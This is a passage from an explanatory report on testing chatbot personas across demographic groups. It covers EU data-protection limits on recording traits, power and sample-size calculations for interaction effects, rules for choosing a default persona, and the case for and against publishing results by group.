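To report results by group, a company needs to know who belongs to each group, and EU law makes some traits much harder to record than others. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. *Article 4a*, in an annotated edition of the AI Act, lists these as data on race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, genetics, sex life and sexual orientation, along with biometric data used to identify people.

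The list of special categories does not include gender, age, personality or experience with AI, although a personality questionnaire that revealed a mental illness would produce health data. A company still needs a legal basis for recording any of these, and must tell people what it is doing and collect no more than it needs. HUMAINE's three traits are age, which is ordinary data, and ethnicity and politics, which are special category data.

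Companies may not process special-category data unless an exception applies. The simplest exception is explicit consent, which suits a study with recruited participants who answer questions about themselves. It is less practical for a product with hundreds of millions of users, many of whom would ignore the question or refuse. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that information that reveals a special trait indirectly, such as a spouse's name that indicates sexual orientation, has the same protection, so a company that inferred users' politics from their chats would face the same restrictions as one that asked.

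The 2026 amendment added another route. Article 4a lets companies use special-category data without consent to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary. The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The European Union has now extended it to other providers and to deployers, so the developer of an ordinary assistant can use it too. The conditions are demanding:

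- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- the company limits access, protects identities and passes the data to nobody else
- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the normal storage period ends
- it records why it needed the data.

Under the first condition, a company would have to explain why it could not test its personas on simulated people of different ethnicities. One good reason is that a simulation can reproduce stereotypes about how groups respond to warmth. Because of the ban on passing the data on, outside researchers could not check the company's analysis as they can with HUMAINE's published dataset.

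For ordinary assistants, the bias must also be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. A test of whether a friendly persona gives worse medical information to one ethnic group would probably qualify, but a test of which persona Conservative voters enjoy more probably would not. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for tight limits of this kind in January 2026.

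Article 4a permits this testing for ordinary assistants but explicitly does not require it. A company looking for the easiest breakdown will therefore start with gender and age. Age is a useful place to start because HUMAINE found its largest differences there, but the evidence that women and men need different personas is weak. The law's list reflects how much harm a leak of the data could cause, which has little to do with how much a trait changes a persona's effect.

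### The three regimes compared

| | US drug trials | New York hiring tools | EU high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must measure | The drug company, or researchers with NIH funding | An independent auditor whom the employer hires | The provider |
| What they compare | Benefits and harms of a treatment | Selection rates or scores | Accuracy and discriminatory impacts |
| Who sees the result | The FDA, and often the public | The public | Deployers and regulators |
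| What can follow | The FDA changes the label or refuses approval | Nothing under this law if the employer publishes | Regulators can demand changes or impose fines |

Only the medical rules require evidence about a product's effects on people, and only medical regulators routinely examine such evidence before a product goes on sale. Even so, the FDA needed 20 years and new studies of driving to change the dose of zolpidem. The original trials were meant to test whether people slept better, so breaking down those results by sex would not have revealed a problem with driving the next morning.

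New York's results are the easiest for outsiders to read, but employers decide whether the law applies to them, and most of those checked had published nothing. The EU AI Act similarly lets providers make the first assessment of whether their system is high-risk, and Article 13 requires results by group only "when appropriate". Regulators can challenge these judgements, but New York's department rarely did so in the law's first two years.

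## Sample sizes and the choice of a default persona

European standards bodies have not yet decided how many people a provider should test in each group. A provider can find the number for a persona with a short calculation. It is usually much larger than the number needed to compare two personas on average, because an interaction effect is a difference between two differences and contains the noise of both.

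### Why an interaction effect takes more people

Suppose N people take part in an experiment. Half get a friendly assistant and half a direct one, and each half contains as many women as men, which makes four sets of N/4 people. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of people's results within each set. The average of n people then has a variance of σ²/n, and the variance of a difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances. This gives:

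- main effect (the persona's average effect on everyone): σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N
- simple effect among women, or among men: σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) = 8σ²/N
- interaction effect (women's simple effect minus men's): 8σ²/N + 8σ²/N = 16σ²/N.

The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is 2σ/√N for the main effect and 4σ/√N for the interaction effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people. A researcher therefore needs four times the sample to detect an interaction effect as large as the main effect, and sixteen times the sample if the interaction is half as large. Gelman (2018) derives the second figure this way in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*.

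The table assumes an average gain of 20 points and a study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. This chance is called the study's power.

| Gains in the two groups | Interaction effect | Sample needed, relative to the main effect | Power to detect the interaction without a larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 40 | 40 | same | 80% |
| 10 and 30 | 20 | 4 times | 29% |
| 15 and 25 | 10 | 16 times | 10% |
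| 18 and 22 | 4 | 100 times | 6% |

Simulated medical trials give similar results. In *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001) found that detecting an interaction as large as the main effect required four times the sample, and detecting one less than a fifth as large required at least 100 times the sample. They considered small interactions much more likely in practice. Gelman's assumption that the interaction is half the size of the main effect is only a starting point. In a later account of the argument, Gelman (2023) accepts that some treatments work in one group and do nothing in another. Those treatments would belong in the first row.

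Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In the third row, only an unusually large estimate can pass the threshold, so the significant estimates average more than three times the true interaction effect. This problem may be common. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found a median power of 18 per cent for interactions of a typical size.

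Researchers can seem to avoid the problem by testing each group separately and finding a significant effect in only one. Suppose a persona helps women and men equally, and the study has 80 per cent power for the main effect. Each group has half the people, so each separate test has about 51 per cent power. In about half of such studies (2 × 0.51 × 0.49), exactly one test would be significant, suggesting a gender difference that doesn't exist. In the simulations in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004), a significant effect appeared in only one subgroup in 7 to 64 per cent of cases, depending on the trial. The research-methods blog Data Colada suggests that this mistake is one reason so many published studies seem to have found interactions.

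### The numbers for the navigation chatbot

Derner and colleagues' navigation experiment, in which people had to find an embassy on a map, produced this pattern. The friendly chatbot's benefit was significant among women but not among men, and the interaction with gender was not significant (p = .14). For someone with typical chatbot experience, their model implies that friendliness raised the success rate from about 57 to 79 per cent among women and from 67 to 73 per cent among men. These gains of 22 and 6 points differ by 16 points.

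The study was designed for 450 to 500 people, mainly to detect small-to-medium differences between three conditions. One condition had written instructions and no chatbot, which left 312 people for the comparison of styles. With 312 people, the 16-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −4 to +36. If the true difference were 16 points, a study of this size would detect it only about a third of the time.

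For 80 per cent power, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. That is 1.96 to reach significance and another 0.84 so that four estimates in five do so. Setting the interaction effect d equal to 2.8 × 4σ/√N gives:

N = 16 × 7.85 × σ²/d²

Here 7.85 comes from squaring 2.8 before rounding it. When the outcome is success or failure, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Over the four rates above, σ² averages 0.2073. Detecting 16 points (d = 0.16) therefore takes about 1,020 people, and detecting 8 points takes about 4,070.

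Derner and colleagues aimed to pay $12 an hour and expected the chatbot version to take 12 minutes, which comes to $2.40 per person. At that rate, paying participants would cost about $2,450 for the 16-point test and $9,800 for the 8-point test, before recruitment fees and staff time.

A company choosing a persona may care more about whether the friendly chatbot hurts men than about the interaction. The estimate for men alone is a gain of 6 points, with a 95 per cent range from about −8 to +21, so a moderate loss is still possible. A study would need about 1,820 men to detect a true gain of 6 points among them. Partial pooling would raise the estimate for men towards the overall gain of 14 points, which is reasonable if the two groups probably respond alike.

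### More groups, personas and tasks

The 16-point test needs about 255 people for each combination of group and persona. If the evaluator wants the same precision in every comparison, each additional group, persona or task multiplies the number of combinations:

| Groups × personas × tasks | Combinations | People and pay for a 16-point difference | People and pay for an 8-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
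| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 1,020 ($2,450) | 4,070 ($9,800) |
| 3 × 3 × 1 | 9 | 2,300 ($5,500) | 9,160 ($22,000) |
| 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 | 6,890 ($16,500) | 27,500 ($66,000) |

These figures assume groups of equal size. If one of two groups makes up only 10 per cent of the sample, the 16-point test requires about 2,830 people instead of 1,020. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment on whether talking to a chatbot shifts people's values, had 200 participants, which gave it 85 per cent power to detect a medium-sized difference between its four conditions. But only eight were 65 or older, an average of two per condition, so a separate result for older people would mean almost nothing. Beside every non-significant result, the paper gives the smallest effect the experiment could reliably have detected. Including this figure in a table of results by group would help readers tell a real absence of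 differences from a lack of data.

More comparisons also mean more false alarms. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level and none of the differences is real. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. With a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the 16-point test would need about 1,940 people to keep the same power.

An evaluator can recruit fewer participants by having each person try both personas. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reports that such mixed designs raised power by 75 per cent in its simulations. The number needed depends on how consistently people perform. If a person's two results have a correlation of 0.5, about 255 people could replace the 1,020, although each would take part for twice as long. In the navigation task, the second attempt would need a new map, because people would already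 know where the embassy was. Using one persona could also change how people respond to the other, so the evaluator would have to vary the order.

### When the breakdown changes the choice

Taken at face value, the navigation study's estimates favor the friendly chatbot for any mix of users. If women make up a share w of the users, the friendly chatbot's average gain is 22w + 6(1 − w), or 6 + 16w, which is always between 6 and 22 points. A company should therefore give everyone the friendly version, even if the 16-point difference is real.

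A company that misread the significant result for women and the non-significant result for men might give men the direct version. By the same estimates, that choice would lower men's success rate by 6 points and reduce the average gain across an even mix of men and women from 14 points to 11.

For the breakdown to matter, one group has to lose. In an invented case, the friendly persona raises success by 22 points in group A and lowers it by 10 points in group B. The best choice now depends on the users:

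| Users in group B | Average gain if everyone gets friendly | Average gain if each group gets its better persona |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +6.0 | +11.0 |
| 80% | −3.6 | +4.4 |

The friendly persona has the better average only if group B makes up less than about 69 per cent of the users.

Large crossovers like this one are also comparatively easy to detect. With equal groups and the same variance as in the navigation study, it would take about 250 people to detect the 32-point interaction and about 1,800 to detect the 6-point average gain. In any crossover between equal groups, the interaction is more than twice the average effect, so a study large enough to detect the average effect will usually detect the interaction too. Showing that group B loses 10 points is harder and takes about 650 people from that group.

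A company therefore doesn't need to measure every group difference precisely. It could use a sample just large enough to detect the smallest loss that would change its choice of default persona. Small differences between groups that both benefit require large samples to measure, and they usually don't change the choice.

### Four rules for choosing a default

When one group gains and another loses, the choice of default persona also depends on the company's goal. Comparing the rules for making this choice requires success rates as well as gains. Suppose the success rate with the plain persona is 50 per cent in group A and 70 per cent in group B, and with the friendly persona it is 72 per cent in group A and 60 per cent in group B.

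| Rule | Half of users in group B | 80% of users in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Best average | Friendly (66% against 60%) | Plain (66% against 62.4%) |
| No group harmed, starting from plain | Plain | Plain |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Friendly (60% against 50%) | Friendly (60% against 50%) |
| User choice, if everyone chooses well | Each group's better persona (71%) | Each group's better persona (70.4%) |

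Choosing the persona with the best average score helps the most people and requires only an aggregate score from a representative sample. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for averaging when developers learn from people's choices between answers. Those choices don't fully determine how much each type of user values an answer. Under weak assumptions, only a weighted sum of the types' scores ranks the answers in the same order for every set of scores that fits the choices. But when scores are averaged, a large group's small gain can outweigh a small group's serious loss.

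A rule that no group may be harmed prevents this. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) gives a version of this rule for medical prediction models that use traits such as age and sex. Each group should get predictions at least as accurate as it would get from a model that ignores the traits, and at least as accurate as it would get by reporting another group's traits. For personas, this would mean that no group does worse with its assigned persona than it would with the common default or with another group's persona.

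Models often fail these conditions. In one of Suriyakumar and colleagues' examples, adding age and sex to a model that screens for sleep apnoea lowered its overall error rate from 20.4 to 19.4 per cent, but raised it from 19.3 to 21.9 per cent among women over 60 and from 23.9 to 26.7 per cent among men under 30. Those groups had 123 and 49 members, so the two increases together amount to only four or five people, although similar effects appeared in separate test data. In four of six medical datasets, the standard way of adding such traits significantly raised the error rate for at least one group. These tests used a lenient 10 per cent significance threshold, so some of the failures may be due to chance.

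The difficulty with forbidding harm is choosing a baseline. The company can't switch from the plain persona to the friendly one, because group B would lose, or from the friendly persona to the plain one, because group A would lose. Whichever persona came first therefore stays, even if it came first by accident. There is some reason to favour an existing persona, since people get used to it. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) notes that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone can trigger a backlash.

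*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) uses a different baseline, which is how well each person does without an assistant. In the navigation study, people with written instructions and no chatbot had the highest success rate. Even if the friendly chatbot harmed neither women nor men compared with the direct one, it may have left both worse off than written instructions would have.

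A company could instead choose the persona with the best result for the worst-off group. In the invented case, it would choose the friendly persona, which raises the lowest success rate from 50 to 60 per cent. But if group A had started at 70 per cent and group B at 50, the same gains and losses would leave them at 92 and 40 per cent, and the company would choose the plain persona. Readers could not apply this rule if a company published only the gains.

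MaxMin-RLHF, a training method for language models, is based on the same idea. It learns a separate scoring model for each group's preferences and trains the assistant to raise the lowest group score (*MPO*, 2025). *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that this worked less well when the minority group was small, which is when the minority most needs it. The paper proposes learning what the groups' preferences have in common and using that to help estimate each group's, much as partial pooling does.

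The worst-off rule has two other weaknesses. It requires a scale that means the same thing in every group. Success rates meet this requirement, but preference scores don't, because adding 10 points to all of one group's scores would leave its choices unchanged and could change which group counts as worst off. The rule is also sensitive to noise. If ten groups have the same true success rate and each estimate has a standard error of 4 points, the lowest estimate will be about 6 points too low on average. A company could therefore choose its default for a group whose low score was due to chance.

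### Letting users decide, or guessing for them

User choice gives the best results in the table, but only because everyone is assumed to choose well. Suppose each person in the even mix picks the persona that suits them with probability q. The average gain over the plain persona is then:

½ × 22q − ½ × 10(1 − q) = 16q − 5

This exceeds the 6 points from giving everyone the friendly persona only if q is above 11/16, or about 69 per cent. People who choose at random gain 3 points on average, half of what they would gain if the company chose for them.

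The same formula applies if the company assigns personas by guessing each person's group. The guesses have to be right more than 69 per cent of the time to beat the single default. In the navigation study, even perfect guesses would not help, because both groups did better with the same persona.

People might not choose well, because they like flattery and agreement, and satisfaction can be a poor guide to success. In the navigation study, frequent chatbot users were more satisfied with the conversation but less likely to find the embassy. Derner and colleagues still prefer user control to assigning a style by gender, which they say could reinforce stereotypes. Letting users choose also respects those who want a certain manner, whether or not it helps them finish a task.

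A menu doesn't remove the need for a default either. OpenAI's warmth menu is set to "Default" until the user changes it, so the company has to apply one of the other rules to everyone who leaves the setting alone. A user who picks a persona may not always see it. ChatGPT drops the Friendly personality's usual manner when a user asks for code, according to OpenAI's help page, and a saved preference for serious answers can also override it.

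### The case for reporting by default

Reporting by default would mean publishing a persona's results for a standard set of groups, whether or not anyone expects them to differ. One argument for this is accountability, since a company that can choose when to publish a breakdown can leave out the unflattering ones. Barocas and colleagues report that after *Gender Shades* was published, a follow-up study found that the three companies had addressed the disparities in their programs. One of them later stopped developing face-analysis systems, and another said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments.

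Those results, however, came from a research project rather than routine company reports, and the differences between groups were very large. Researchers have not found similarly large differences for personas, so routine tables may attract little attention. Outsiders could still check them, particularly if the company set its groups and measures before the test.

Routine reporting can also reveal problems in groups that nobody thought to check. Barocas and colleagues cite a comparison of six programs that identify household objects in photographs from fifty countries. All six were much less accurate on photographs from poorer countries and households. A developer who checked only gender and race would have missed this. But a fixed list of groups has the same limitation, since it covers only the traits on the list. Releasing anonymised individual results would help more with unexpected groups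 than a standard table, but would put privacy at greater risk.

The best argument is that small studies become useful when their results are combined. No single study the size of the navigation experiment could reliably detect an 8-point difference, but thirteen of them would include 4,056 people who used a chatbot, which is almost enough. A later researcher could combine the studies if each report included the simple effects with standard errors. *Osteoarthritis subpopulations and implications for clinical trial design* recommends combining trials to search for subgroup effects, and treating differences found after the fact as unreliable until dedicated trials or combined analyses replicate them.

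Combining small studies works only if researchers report every result. If they publish a breakdown only when it is statistically significant, the combined estimate will be too large, because significant estimates from small studies exaggerate the true difference. The studies must also be comparable. Averaging the effect of a friendly navigation chatbot with that of an extraverted shopping assistant would give a precise estimate that is hard to interpret. Shared definitions of the personas, groups and outcomes would therefore be as valuable as full reporting.

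### The case against, and some replies

False alarms are the main objection. A table with 20 comparisons will often contain at least one, and readers may remember that one and ignore the rest. Burke (2015, *BMJ*) compares a subgroup analysis to a diagnostic test, where the meaning of a positive result depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Suppose 10 in every 100 group differences that evaluators test are real. At 80 per cent power, they will find 8 of the 10, along with 4.5 false alarms among the other 90, so about 64 per cent of their significant results will be real. At the navigation study's power of about a third, that share falls to about 43 per cent. Even 10 in 100 may be optimistic, since differences by sex in medicine were significant barely more often than chance would predict.

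Gelman would reply that researchers should stop sorting interactions into significant and non-significant ones, and accept that most estimates will be very uncertain. They could publish a table of each group's partially pooled effect with its 95 per cent range, and mark which comparisons they had planned. This addresses the statistical problem but relies on careful readers. MIT Sloan claimed more in its publicity for the personality-pairing experiment than the estimates supported, and a company's marketing department might do the same.

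A table of results by gender or age could also encourage stereotyped defaults, such as a friendly assistant for women and a curt one for men. Even when an average difference is real, many people will not fit it. People may object to having their gender or ethnicity recorded for this purpose, and Barocas and colleagues warn that datasets with such labels can cause harm.

But companies can act on stereotypes without any data, and publishing results that show no difference is one way to challenge them. Kadoma and colleagues expected hesitant writing suggestions to make women and non-binary people feel more included, but found no such effect. A company can also publish results by group without using a person's group to choose their persona, and Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend making this distinction clear to people when collecting data on race. The concern about labels is harder to answer,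 and is a reason to rely on volunteers who state their own traits.

Cost is a weaker objection for a large company than for a university laboratory. A company can run the 8-point test for less than $10,000 in participant pay, or run it on its live product if it already knows its users' ages. For a small laboratory, the same test may use up the budget for several other experiments. Adding a question about age or gender to an existing study costs almost nothing, but the estimates may be too uncertain to guide a decision until someone combines them with other estimates.

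Larger studies also leave fewer participants for testing other personas. The 27,500 people in the largest design above could instead compare 27 pairs of personas, with about 1,020 people per pair. With the navigation study's variance, each comparison would have 80 per cent power to detect an average difference of 8 points. If most users respond similarly, finding a better persona for everyone would help them more than measuring small differences between groups.
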